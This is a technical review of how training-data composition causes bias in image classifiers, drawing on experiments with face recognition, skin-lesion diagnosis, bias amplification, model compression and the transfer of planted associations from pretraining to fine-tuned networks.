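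### When extra pictures of a group change little

Some groups gain nothing from better representation. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, fine-tuned networks on datasets of fixed size while varying one group's share from 0% to 100%. Networks trained on chest X-rays did equally well on older patients whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. Networks trained on pictures of skin lesions were almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the fine-tuning data included none from that source. Neither a group's rarity in pretraining nor the network's initial performance on that group consistently predicted whether the group would benefit.

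Their explanation concerns the vector that the network computes just before its final step. If pictures of two groups with the same label produce similar vectors, whatever the network learns from one group carries over to the other. They measure the difference by total variation distance, which is the largest gap, over all possible regions, between the probabilities that the two groups' vectors fall in that region. If this distance is at most $\varepsilon$ for every label, and two training sets differ only in their group shares, then

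$$|\Delta \text{Acc}_g| \le 2\varepsilon + |\Delta \text{Acc}| ,$$

where the left side is the change in accuracy on the group and $\Delta\text{Acc}$ the change overall. With $\varepsilon=0.02$ and an overall change of half a point, rebalancing can alter the group's accuracy by at most 4.5 points. The theorem works in one direction only, since a large distance permits a large effect but does not guarantee one.

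In a test on handwritten digits, for example, a network had to tell even digits from odd ones. Its vectors were nearly the same for red and green digits, and withholding one colour hardly affected accuracy. The vectors differed between digits under 5 and digits over 5, and accuracy on either group dropped sharply as its share of the data fell. The constant $\sigma_g$ in the error curve is therefore close to zero for a group whose pictures resemble everyone else's in the features the network uses.

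It is unclear whether skin tone behaves like the digit's colour or like the digit itself. When Alloula and colleagues fine-tuned two large radiology models, balancing the data by gender or race had little effect, whereas balancing it by type of image raised accuracy by two or three points. This result may not transfer to photo apps, because ordinary photographs show skin colour and X-rays do not. The groupings were also coarse, and Alloula and colleagues warn that finding no effect for white versus non-white patients does not show that ethnicity is irrelevant. Before paying for new pictures, the developer of a photo app could measure how far apart the app's own network places images of light- and dark-skinned people.

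### How a label becomes linked to a group

Learned associations do not depend on a shortage of examples. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, use Bayes' rule to separate what a picture shows of the labelled thing, $x$, from an attribute such as the group of the person in it, $a$. The probability of label $y$ is

$$P(y\mid x,a)=P(y)\cdot\frac{P(x\mid y)}{P(x)}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x)}{P(a\mid x)} .$$

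The probability of a label depends on three factors. The first is how common the label is, and the second is how well the visible object fits it. The third is a demographic group's share of the pictures with the label, divided by its share of all pictures that look alike in other respects. When this ratio is above 1, the presence of someone from the group raises the probability of the label.

If a group makes up 2% of the pictures under every label, the ratio is 0.02/0.02 = 1 and the group's rarity cancels out. Yang, Zhang and colleagues state that an imbalance between groups lowers the model's confidence for the rare one. That is plausible for a network trained on limited data, but the formula does not imply it when the group is equally rare under every label. With unlimited data of the same composition, sparse-representation errors would largely disappear, because they come from having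 too few examples. A learned association between group and label would remain, because using the group as evidence is correct if the world looks like the training set.

A label can become associated with a demographic group even when the people pictured under that label are split evenly between groups. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pictures, 1% of which are labelled "violin". The violinists are split evenly between two groups, but one of those groups makes up only 5% of the people in the other pictures.

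| | Rare group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures labelled "violin" | 50 | 50 |
| Other pictures | 495 | 9,405 |
| Share labelled "violin" | 9.2% | 0.53% |

The violinist label is about 17 times more likely for a picture of someone from the rare group than for a picture of anyone else. This link arises because the group is scarce in the other categories, not because the data contains too many violinists from that group. The balancing tool that the ImageNet team proposed could have had the same side effect. A classifier trained on a few balanced categories alongside unbalanced ones would have learned to associate the rarer groups with the balanced labels.

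These associations cause most of their errors on ambiguous pictures. Suppose a user photographs a friend holding something wooden and half hidden, and what the camera captures is 20 times more likely if the object is a violin than if it is anything else. Combining this evidence with the prior odds gives "violin" a probability of 67% if the friend belongs to the rare group and 10% otherwise, so an app with a threshold of 0.5 tags the violin only in the first case. If the violin is in plain view and the evidence is 10,000 to 1, the probabilities are 99.9% and 98%, and the app tags it in both cases.

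By the same arithmetic, a group's share within a label means little unless it is compared with the group's share of the whole collection. In COCO, a widely used collection of everyday scenes, ovens are associated with women, even though men appear in 56% of the pictures of people with ovens. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, point out that men outnumber women about 2.5 to 1 in the whole collection, so the figure would be about 71% if ovens were unrelated to gender. In ImageNet's people categories, dark skin is more than five times as common under "basketball player" as on average, and researchers have looked for that link in trained networks.

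### Why an unfamiliar face can receive an animal label

A standard classifier with a fixed list computes a score $s_k$ for each label and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} .$$

When a classifier's label probabilities must add up to 1, they do so even if every label fits the image badly. Unless the list includes a "none of these" option, some label must rank first. CLIP-style classifiers also always pick the phrase closest to the image. Apple's network scores each label separately, so it can return no label.

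Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that a classifier forced to choose a label can do so with great confidence. Their theorem covers ReLU networks, a common type whose basic operation replaces negative numbers with zero. As almost any input to such a network is multiplied by larger and larger factors, the probability of some label approaches 1. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to photographs, whose pixel values have an upper limit. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adding a class that receives the high probability when an input is far from the training data.

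Experiments on actual images suggest the opposite. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on increasingly unfamiliar inputs across eight datasets. The outputs tended to move towards a constant prediction close to the label frequencies in the training set. Unfamiliar inputs produced smaller internal vectors, so the output depended mostly on the parts of the network that do not vary with the picture. If all labels are about equally common, the network will have low confidence in each of them, and a sensible threshold would suppress the tag. But if some labels are much more common, the shift favours those, and in a photo app the most common labels are more likely to describe people than wild animals.

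So neither result explains an animal label very well. A dark-skinned face also isn't as far from the training data as random noise is, because it has eyes and a mouth and usually a body in clothes. The Bayes calculation offers a better explanation. Suppose that "person" and an animal with a dark face each have the same number of training pictures, and that dark colouring around the face appears in 90% of the animal pictures but only 2% of the pictures of people. Colour alone then favours the animal by 45 to 1. If the network has learned enough about the shape of faces to favour "person" by 20 to 1, the animal label is still more likely by 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69%. If the share of dark-skinned people under "person" rises to 20%, the colour evidence shrinks to 4.5 to 1 and "person" becomes the more likely label, with a probability of 82%.

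No picture in this invented training set pairs a person with the animal. The network has learned to link a colour with a label, and the link is strong because few people in the data had that colour. The two causes combine here, since scarcity under one label strengthens an association with another. Ordinary training does nothing to discourage this error in particular, because the penalty $-\log p_y$ depends only on the probability of the correct label. Mistaking a person for an animal is therefore penalised no more than mistaking a person for a statue.

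### When a model exaggerates the skew

A model can also show a stronger pattern than its training data. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, studied imSitu, a collection of pictures labelled with an activity and the person doing it. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training pictures of cooking, but in only 16% of the pictures that the trained model labelled as cooking. For each activity they computed the share of one gender,

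$$b(o,g)=\frac{c(o,g)}{\sum_{g'}c(o,g')} ,$$

where $c(o,g)$ counts pictures of activity $o$ performed by gender $g$, and compared the value in the training set with the value in the model's output. Over 212 activities, the dominant gender's share grew by 5 percentage points on average, and by 7.2 points for activities that were already more than 70% one gender.

A classifier can exaggerate a skew in its training data simply by choosing the most probable label. If two-thirds of the women in blurry kitchen pictures are cooking, a network that can detect the woman but not the pan maximizes its accuracy by always outputting "cooking". It is then right 67% of the time, compared with 56% if it reproduced the true proportion by guessing "cooking" two-thirds of the time. A 67% tendency in the data therefore becomes 100% in the output. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) proves a related result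 for classifiers that over-predict the more common label. Exaggeration can be unavoidable, even for the most accurate classifier possible, when the features separate the labels less well than the labels' frequencies do.

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues set the skew themselves in an artificial test. They inverted the colours of some images to create two groups, inverted and not inverted, and made inversion more common among images with one of two labels. The networks consistently amplified the skew when it was partial. They showed no amplification when the groups were balanced across labels or, on one dataset, when group and label matched completely, since a total skew cannot grow.

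The amplification depended on which signal was easier to pick up. Inversion was obvious and the objects were hard to recognise, and early in training the networks relied heavily on inversion. When Hall and colleagues had the networks predict inversion instead, with the object defining the group, the early outputs were less skewed than the data. Very small networks amplified more than medium-sized ones, probably because they could extract only the easy signal, and very large ones amplified more again. More training data eventually reduced the effect. A person's skin tone or gender is often easier to see than a small object in their hand, so photographs probably resemble the version of the task that amplified the skew. However, the images were tiny, and the task had only two labels and two groups.

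The size of the effect in real photographs is less certain than the early figures suggest. Zhao and colleagues used a model that predicted both the person's gender and the activity or object, and their score combines errors in the two. In COCO, men's share of keyboard pictures rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the model's output. Wang and Russakovsky found that the model under-predicted keyboards in pictures of men, and that the share rose because it too often labelled people near keyboards as men. When they reset the threshold so that the model predicted "man" as often as men occur, average amplification in COCO fell from 0.040 to 0.001. A photo app that never labels gender cannot misjudge a person's gender because of a keyboard, but it can still mislabel an object because of who is in the picture. The original score does not measure that second kind of error separately.

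Researchers also use the word for a different phenomenon, a widening of the gap in error rates. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, compare one model trained on two groups together, $\hat f$, with separate models for each, $\hat f_1$ and $\hat f_2$:

$$\text{ADD}=\frac{|R_2(\hat f)-R_1(\hat f)|}{|R_2(\hat f_2)-R_1(\hat f_1)|} ,$$

with each error averaged over possible training sets. A ratio above 1 means that pooling the groups has widened the gap. They derive formulas showing that this can happen even with groups of equal size and no spurious correlation, if the groups differ in how variable their features are and in how those features relate to the correct answer. Stopping training early or penalising large weights can bring the ratio back towards 1. Pooling can help as well. In a test on coloured digits, they gave wrong labels to 5%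 of the red digits and 25% of the green ones, and the shared network had a much smaller gap than the separate ones, because it learned the green digits partly from the cleaner red examples. The theory assumes a simplified linear network and normally distributed data, so it shows what is possible more than what a given product will do.

In the same theory, some differences in error between groups persist however large the model becomes. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 vision-language models. The rank correlation between a model's size and its performance was 0.68 on ImageNet, 0.48 on a test with one spurious correlation and 0.05 on a test with several. The size and quality of the training data correlated more consistently with accuracy on the worst-served group than model size did. These are correlations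 across models that differ in many ways, but they fit the Bayes calculation, in which a bigger network still relies on evidence that works on its training set.

### What each cause predicts

| | Sparse-representation error | Learned association |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern of wrong labels | Spread over several labels, varying between retrained networks | One label or a few, recurring in every network |
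| Confidence | Usually lower than for other groups | Higher for the linked label |
| Adding varied pictures of the group | Error falls, fastest at first | Link weakens as the group appears under other labels |
| Adding pictures with the same pairing | May help a little | Link strengthens |

The row on wrong labels is unreliable, although it looks like the most useful one for an outsider, who can see only a product's output. In the example of the animal label, scarcity makes the classifier give many dark-skinned faces the same wrong label, and with slightly different numbers it would do so with high confidence. The drift that Kang and colleagues observed also produces consistent answers, although usually with low confidence.

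Blurred or noisy information can have the same effect without any pairing in the data. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) shows that a model fitted to noisy measurements pulls its predictions towards the population average. Suppose an app rates the severity of a rash from 0 to 100, the average in the training set is 50, and noise shrinks each prediction's distance from that average by a fifth. A small group whose true average is 80 then gets an average rating of 74, which is 6 points too low. The majority, whose true average is 48, gets 48.4. The app underrates the small group because that group's average is far from the overall average, which the majority largely determines.

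Adding varied pictures should help with both causes, so a fall in errors does not reliably show a developer which one was responsible. In the violin example, 500 new pictures of the rare group without violins would cut the share labelled "violin" from 9.2% to 4.8%, but they would also give the network more faces to learn from. Removing the link completely would take almost 9,000. The benefit is larger when the pairing is stronger. *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (2026) reports that rebalancing a set of coloured digits helped more as the skew increased.

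The two predictions are opposite only when the new pictures repeat the old pairing. Fifty more violinists from the rare group would raise the share labelled "violin" from 9.2% to 16.8%. A company would not ship such a network, but a researcher can train one. A milder experiment is to train once on half of a dataset and once on all of it, keeping its composition the same. With the invented error curve above, doubling the data from 50,000 to 100,000 pictures reduces the rare group's error from 9.7% to 7.4%, while the violin ratio stays at 17. Even this comparison needs care, because Hall and colleagues found that amplification changes with the amount of data. A model's use of an association can therefore weaken even when the association in the data does not.

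## Experiments that change the mix of people in the training data

Researchers can measure how much a group's share of the training pictures matters by training the same network several times on datasets that differ only in who is pictured, then testing every version on the same pictures. If the versions differ in accuracy by more than repeated training runs on the same dataset usually do, the mix of people is responsible. Comparing networks trained on ImageNet and LAION-400M cannot establish this, because the two datasets also differ in size, labels and sources.

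These experiments isolate the effect of only the training stage that the researchers vary. Several of the networks below were first pretrained on ImageNet, so every version had already seen the same people there. The networks are also research models, mostly trained on a few thousand pictures, whereas Apple pretrained its backbone on a few hundred million. The experiments can show whether errors rise or fall when the mix changes, but not how often a particular photo app is wrong.

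### How fast error falls as a group's share rises

In 2021 Rolf and colleagues ran this experiment on five datasets, two of which contained images. The first image dataset had 20,000 small pictures of birds, horses, cars and planes, and a network had to classify each subject as travelling by air or by land. The two groups, animals and vehicles, each had as many air pictures as land pictures, so changing the share of animals did not change how common either label was. The second dataset came from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive of close-up photographs of skin lesions. The network had to separate malignant lesions from benign ones, and the groups were patients under 55 and patients aged 55 or over. The team fixed the total number of training pictures at 10,000 for the first task and 4,092 for the second, varied one group's share from 0% to 100%, and ran ten trials.

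Average error rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training images, and in the lesion task when older patients made up less than 20%. Away from these extremes, average error was nearly flat, but the error for each group could still change considerably. A developer who looks only at average error would have little reason to prefer a 30% share to a 60% share, even though the choice shifts errors from one group to the other.

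For the lesions, Rolf and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen malignant lesion a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They then fitted the error curve described earlier, with a separate exponent for each group. For animals the exponent was 0.47, so doubling the number of animal pictures cuts the error by about 28%, and halving the error takes a little over four times as many pictures. For patients aged 55 or over, the exponent was only 0.20. Doubling their pictures closes 13% of the gap to a perfect AUC, and halving the gap would take 32 times as many. In the fitted curve, adding pictures of younger patients barely improved performance for older ones, although younger patients benefited from a larger total.

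The figure of 32 is right only if the curve holds far beyond the data, which is a large assumption. Rolf and colleagues tested such forecasts on book reviews, their largest dataset. They fitted curves to a pilot sample of 5,000 reviews, half of history books and half of fantasy, and used the curves to choose the mix for a new dataset that would minimise the error on whichever genre did worse. On average, the chosen mixes did better than both an even split and the genres' natural shares. But the choice depended heavily on which reviews were in the pilot. Across ten pilots, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost 0 to 4% when the new dataset was the same size as the pilot, and from almost 0 to 82% when it was eight times as large. A company that photographs 5,000 people and uses a fitted curve to plan a collection of 40,000 could easily get a useless recommendation.

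Later experiments cast further doubt on the curves. Alloula and colleagues found the fitted power curves so unstable that they used straight lines instead. Their results on X-rays and skin lesions, described earlier, come from retraining only a network's last step. When they retrained whole networks or trained them from scratch, the effect on the training penalty was up to ten times as large. Experiments that adjust only the last step may therefore understate how much composition matters when a company builds a model from scratch.

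### Equal shares of faces, unequal accuracy

In face recognition, unlike tagging, the network decides whether two pictures show the same person. Photo apps use it to sort a library by who is in each picture. In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) tested whether training a face recognition network on equal shares of each group produces equal accuracy across groups.

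The team took its training images from a collection of faces sorted into four groups, labelled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. Every training set had 5,000 people with 18 pictures each. The team tried 89 mixes, ranging from an even split to a single group, many of them close to even. They tested each network on 6,000 pairs of pictures per group. The table gives the percentage of pairs that one of the networks, ArcFace, judged correctly after training on some of these mixes. The last column is the variance of the four accuracies, which the team used as its measure of bias.

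| Training mix | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of each group | 71.7 | 71.7 | 80.7 | 75.3 | 74.8 | 13.5 |
| 30% African, 23.3% of each other group | 73.0 | 71.8 | 79.3 | 75.2 | 74.8 | 8.2 |
| All African | 78.9 | 71.1 | 77.3 | 76.7 | 76.0 | 8.8 |
| All Caucasian | 66.5 | 73.1 | 84.2 | 76.9 | 75.2 | 40.9 |
| All Asian | 55.7 | 66.0 | 63.0 | 62.6 | 61.8 | 14.2 |
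| 25% African, 75% Asian | 71.5 | 70.2 | 72.1 | 70.4 | 71.0 | 0.6 |

When trained on equal shares of each group, the network was 9 points more accurate on Caucasian faces than on African or Asian ones. The main reason seems to be that the groups' training pictures were not equally useful. A network trained only on Asian faces was less accurate on Asian faces (66.0%) than a network trained only on African faces was (71.1%), so the number of pictures from a group cannot be all that matters. Gwilliam and colleagues noticed that Asian and Indian faces fill more of the frame in the training pictures than in the test pictures, which may have made those training pictures less useful. They doubt this is the whole explanation. If it were, an even split between African and Caucasian faces should have been the fairest mix, but its variance was 15.2.

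The mix of 25% African and 75% Asian faces gave the most equal result, but a developer should not copy it. Compared with the even split, accuracy fell by almost 9 points on Caucasian faces and almost 5 on Indian faces, and it did not rise on African or Asian faces. A developer cannot tell from variance alone whether a result is more equal because accuracy fell for some groups or because it improved for the worst-served group, so they need to check each group's accuracy as well.

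Gwilliam and colleagues also highlight the drop in variance from 13.5 to 8.2 when the African share rises from 25% to 30%, but that comparison is weak. Among the 23 mixes closest to even, in which every share is within 5 percentage points of 25%, the variance ranged from 8.2 to 14.3, and the exactly even mix had the second-highest value. This looks more like the result of an unlucky training run than a harm caused by balance. The evidence in favour of African faces is stronger for mixes further from even. Training on African faces alone gave both a higher average and a lower variance than the even split. This doesn't show that African faces are inherently better for training, since the result may depend on how the images in this particular collection were found.

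The team also compared two ways of enlarging a dataset. Starting from 2,500 people per group with 10 pictures each, they added 12,500 pictures of one group, either five more of each person already in that group or ten each of 1,250 new people. Adding pictures of the same people raised accuracy more than adding new people in all but one comparison. This makes sense for recognition, where the network has to learn how one face varies with lighting and angle. A classifier that must learn what babies look like would probably gain more from pictures of new babies, though this experiment did not test that.

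### Sex and age in pictures of skin lesions

In May 2026, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues published a more careful version of the design in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*. They varied the sex and age of the patients in lesion pictures from the ISIC archive. Random selection would have let other factors vary too, since older patients have more malignant lesions and men outnumber women in the archive. The team instead used linear programming, a method for finding the best solution that satisfies a list of constraints, to select the largest possible dataset with exactly the required proportions of men and women, age groups, and malignant and benign lesions. Before this step, they discarded duplicates and repeated pictures of the same patient, which cut about 71,000 images to 35,884.

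To study the effect of sex, the researchers built seven training sets that were 0%, 5%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 95% and 100% women. Each had about 3,500 pictures, half of them malignant and half from patients over 60. They repeated each mix five times with different selections of patients and tested the resulting classifiers on equal numbers of men and women.

The networks mostly did better on the sex that was more common in their training data. Networks trained on men alone, or on 95% men, were clearly better at classifying men's lesions, while networks trained only on women were better for women by a smaller margin. When women made up 95% of the dataset, the ordinary network did equally well for both sexes, so fewer than 200 pictures of men, 5% of the dataset, were enough to close the gap. The same number of pictures of women in a dataset of men did not close it. Raumanns and colleagues suggest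 that the networks rely on cues specific to men, such as body hair, but they did not test this explanation. They also ran no significance tests, because they considered five repetitions too few, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

The results for age were different. The team made three training mixes using five age brackets, one skewed towards younger patients, one even and one skewed towards older patients. Under all three, the networks did best on patients aged 50 or under and generally worst on those over 80. In the older mix, the youngest bracket made up 5% of the data (about 120 training pictures) and the oldest made up 35% (about 820). The youngest patients still had the highest AUC, so a shortage of older patients cannot explain the gap.

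Raumanns and colleagues think that wrinkles, uneven pigment and visible blood vessels make lesions on old skin harder to classify. If so, the error for older patients would contain more noise, in the sense used in the theory section. Their data also support another possible explanation. Within the youngest bracket (birth to 50), benign lesions came from patients of all ages, but malignant ones came mostly from patients near 50. A network that recognises very young skin could therefore label a lesion benign and usually be right without learning anything about the lesion. This learned association would improve the measured performance for the youngest group, and balancing the brackets would not remove it.

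The team also tried two training methods meant to reduce the gaps. One made the network predict the patient's sex or age along with the diagnosis. The other penalised it for features that reveal sex or age. Both reduced the sex gap in some mixes, but neither fixed it in datasets dominated by men or removed the age gap. When 95% of the patients were men, the part of the network that predicted sex labelled nearly everyone male, so it added almost no useful information.

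### Lesion pictures from elsewhere

A skin-checking app receives pictures from many cameras, so results from one archive may not apply to it. Raumanns and colleagues tested their networks, without further training, on two outside datasets: 1,179 smartphone photographs from Brazil and 1,011 pictures from Italy taken through a dermatoscope, the magnifying instrument also used for the ISIC pictures.

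Performance dropped on both outside sets, and more on the smartphone photographs. The effect of the sex mix was weaker there than on the ISIC pictures, and on the Italian pictures men and women had similar results under most mixes. In the Brazilian set, the classifiers still did better on patients aged 50 or under, and about equally well on the four older brackets. The Italian set does not record age. For an app whose users photograph their own moles, the change of camera may matter more than whether the training set was 50% or 75% male. But the outside sets also differ from ISIC in country and in the mix of diagnoses, so the experiment cannot show how much of the drop was due to the camera.

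The total size of the dataset probably also matters. Raumanns and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier test of a skin-cancer classifier approved for sale. Its developers had trained it on more than 150,000 images, most of them of men, yet its performance did not differ significantly between the sexes. A dataset of 150,000 images in which 60% showed men would still contain 60,000 images of women. This fits the prediction that sparse-representation errors depend more on the number of images of a group than on the group's share of the dataset, although the two classifiers also differed in other ways.

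### Varying skin tone itself

Experiments that vary sex or age are an imperfect guide to the effects of varying skin tone. In a close-up of a mole, a patient's sex shows only indirectly, through hair or the thickness of the skin, whereas skin tone sets the colour of nearly every pixel around the lesion and the contrast between the lesion and its surroundings. Leaving dark skin out of the training data therefore probably deprives a network of more information than leaving out women. Skin cancer also differs in frequency and appearance between light- and dark-skinned people, so changing the mix of skin tones can change the mix of diseases.

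Shah, Sankhe and colleagues (2025) varied skin tone directly in *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness*. They combined two public collections of clinical photographs and kept 2,110 pictures with a clear diagnosis. Only 216 of these showed the two darkest Fitzpatrick types. After they reserved 50 of those 216 for testing, about 165 remained, so they limited every training set to 165 pictures. One set held equal numbers of light, medium and dark skin, and each of the others held only one of these groups. All had roughly equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions. The table gives the average AUC over 20 runs.

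| Training pictures | Tested on types 1–2 (light) | Types 3–4 (medium) | Types 5–6 (dark) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Light only | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Medium only | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Dark only | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

Leaving out dark skin lowered the AUC for dark-skinned patients from 0.93 to 0.88. Including about 55 pictures of dark skin, a third of the balanced set, was enough to match the AUC achieved with 165. For light-skinned patients, training only on dark skin lowered the AUC from 0.83 to 0.79, training only on medium skin did not lower it (0.84), and training on 165 pictures of light skin raised it to 0.87. The mix of skin tones therefore affected accuracy for both dark-skinned and light-skinned patients, but hardly affected it for patients with medium skin.

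Balancing the training data did not close the gap, though. With equal shares, the light-skinned group had the worst AUC, 0.10 below the dark-skinned group, which is the reverse of what researchers usually find in skin classifiers. All groups had the same number of pictures, so a shortage cannot be the reason. The most likely explanation is that the test pictures of light skin were harder to diagnose, perhaps because they showed different conditions. In a dataset with few dark-skinned patients, this difference in difficulty could cancel out the effect of the shortage, and the developer would see equal AUCs and wrongly conclude that the training data were adequate.

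Shah and colleagues also replaced the light and medium sets with one mixed set of the same size. The AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.84 for light skin, which was statistically significant, and from 0.89 to 0.86 for medium skin, which was not. A broad category such as "light to medium" can therefore hide the needs of the groups within it. This is a particular concern for dark skin, because the Fitzpatrick scale divides it less finely.

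These are the most direct figures on skin tone here, but they come from very small training sets and 50 test pictures per group. They also concern medical diagnosis, whereas a network that tags babies, dogs and musical instruments has much more information about shape to use. Such a network may depend less on skin colour, or it may use skin colour as a shortcut.

### What balancing fixes and what it leaves

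The experiments mostly support collecting more pictures of a group when the problem is that the training data has too few of them. The evidence is clearest when the group is almost absent. Beyond that point, further balancing often helps little.

When new pictures are unavailable, a developer can give existing pictures of underrepresented groups more weight in training, though this adds no new people to the data. Rolf and colleagues found that weighting helped most on their image datasets when a group's share was tiny, but that it helped less than a better mix of pictures would have. *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (Paxton, Dehghani and colleagues, 2025) refined the method for skin tone. The researchers computed the typology angle for the skin pixels around each lesion, measured how far each picture was from the typical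 skin tone in the dataset, and gave rarer tones more weight. This avoids dividing skin tone into a few categories, and they report that it worked better than weighting by category.

Paxton and colleagues also found that accuracy tended to be higher for skin tones with more training pictures. This is a correlation within one dataset, not the result of changing the mix, so pictures of rare tones may also have been harder to classify for other reasons. Their measure of rarity treats very light and very dark skin alike, so the correlation does not by itself show a disadvantage for dark skin.

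Learned associations are harder to remove by balancing the data. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2019), Tianlu Wang, Jieyu Zhao and colleagues selected pictures so that each label appeared equally often with men and with women, trained a network on them, and checked how well a second model could guess the person's gender from the network's output. The network still amplified the link between labels and gender, about as much as it did without balancing. They attribute this to content in the pictures that the labels don't record. For example, men and women might appear equally often in pictures labelled "oven", but with most of the women in home kitchens and most of the men in restaurants. A network could then still learn to associate steel counters and white jackets with men.

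In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of skew in vision-language models: a general preference for one group, and links between a group and particular concepts, such as occupations. They developed a method that balances both in the training data. Fine-tuning on balanced data was effective against the general preference but less so against the specific links. Balancing tended to improve the model's accuracy as a classifier but could make it worse at matching pictures with captions. The 2019 result therefore still holds in part, since balancing can weaken an association but developers cannot assume the association is gone.

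Removing images from the training data sometimes improves a classifier. In one of Rolf and colleagues' tests on the ISIC archive of skin images, a single study called SONIC supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images. All of SONIC's lesions are benign, and many of its pictures show brightly coloured patches. A network can learn to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion is benign, which doesn't help with patients who have no patch. When the team left SONIC out, the AUC on pictures from the other studies rose from 0.890 to 0.905, even though the training set shrank by over two-fifths. They attribute the gain to differences between SONIC and the other studies, but did not isolate the patches as the cause. A photo company could face a similar choice about whether to leave out a large batch of stock photographs that shows one group in a single kind of setting.

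### Shrinking a model to fit a phone

Engineers often compress a trained network before putting it on a phone. They can delete the weights that contribute least (pruning) or store each weight with fewer digits (quantization). Both methods can make a network much smaller with almost no loss of average accuracy.

Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, found that compression mainly harmed performance on a small subset of pictures, a loss that an average can conceal. Pruning did the most harm on features that were rare in the training data, and where those features belonged to a demographic group, it widened an existing gap. A plausible reason is that a weight used only for rare pictures contributes little on average, so a program that prunes the least useful weights tends to remove it.

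Compression can therefore undo some of the gains from a better training mix. If a company collects several thousand more pictures of dark-skinned babies, the full network may learn to label them correctly, while the pruned copy loses that ability and still passes a test of average accuracy. The experiments on skin lesions and faces above used uncompressed research networks, so they would not reveal such a loss. To detect it, the company has to measure each group's error on the compressed version it ships.

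## Experiments on whether pretraining bias survives fine-tuning

A company that fine-tunes a pretrained network can seldom change the millions of pictures that someone else used to pretrain it. Even if the company checks that its own few thousand pictures are well balanced, a skew in a pretraining set such as ImageNet could cause errors in its product, depending on how much of the pretrained network's behaviour fine-tuning overwrites. To measure this, researchers pretrain one network on skewed data and another on data without the skew, fine-tune both on the same new pictures and compare them.

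### What fine-tuning leaves unchanged

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, start with a very simple classifier. It multiplies each measurement of a picture by a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total is above zero. Write $x_i$ for the measurements of the $i$-th new picture, $y_i$ for its label (0 or 1) and $w$ for the weights. One training step on that picture changes the weights by

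$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\big(\sigma(w^\top x_i) - y_i\big)\,x_i ,$$

where $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The expression in brackets is a single number, so the change always points along $x_i$. After any number of steps, the weights equal the pretrained weights $w_{src}$ plus some combination of the new pictures' measurements. Now take a direction $v$ that none of the new pictures covers, meaning that $v^\top x_i = 0$ for all of them. Then

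$$v^\top w = v^\top w_{src},$$

and the classifier responds to $v$ exactly as it did before fine-tuning. Such directions must exist whenever there are fewer new pictures than measurements.

Suppose a classifier separates dogs from cats using three measurements: fur, ears and whether a person is in the picture. In pretraining, dogs often appeared with their owners, so the weights for "dog" are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.9. The fine-tuning pictures show no people, so the third measurement is always 0 and its weight stays at 0.9, while the others rise to, say, 1.3 and 1.1. A user then photographs a cat on someone's lap. The fur measures −0.3 and the ears −0.2, which both point to a cat and together contribute −0.61, but the person adds 0.9. The total is 0.29, so the classifier labels the photo "dog".

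The example leaves out weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step and would slowly reduce the 0.9 weight. It is also much simpler than a deep network, where fine-tuning can change how the network computes its measurements. The mathematics gives a reason to expect old associations to persist, but experiments are needed to find out how often they do.

### A yellow square on the dogs

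Salman and colleagues first planted an association between dogs and a small yellow square. They added the square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, left the labels unchanged and pretrained a ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network, on the altered collection. They then fine-tuned it on other collections, including pictures of cars, flowers and food, none of which contained the square. Finally, they added the square to the test pictures that the fine-tuned network had classified correctly and counted how many it then got wrong.

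On every new task, the square caused more errors in networks pretrained on the altered ImageNet than in those pretrained on the original. The effect was larger when the team retrained only the last layer. When they also put squares on the new training pictures, spread evenly across the labels so that the square did not predict the label, the outcome depended on which layers they retrained.

| New training pictures | Last layer retrained | Whole network retrained |
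|---|---|---|
| No squares | Square causes errors | Square causes errors, but fewer |
| Squares spread evenly over all labels | Some of the effect remains | Effect disappears |

Freezing the earlier layers matters because the last layer receives only the vector they produce. If they produce much the same numbers for a yellow square as for a dog's muzzle, the last layer cannot stop using the square as a cue without also losing the muzzle. Retraining the whole network can separate the two, provided that the new pictures contain yellow squares.

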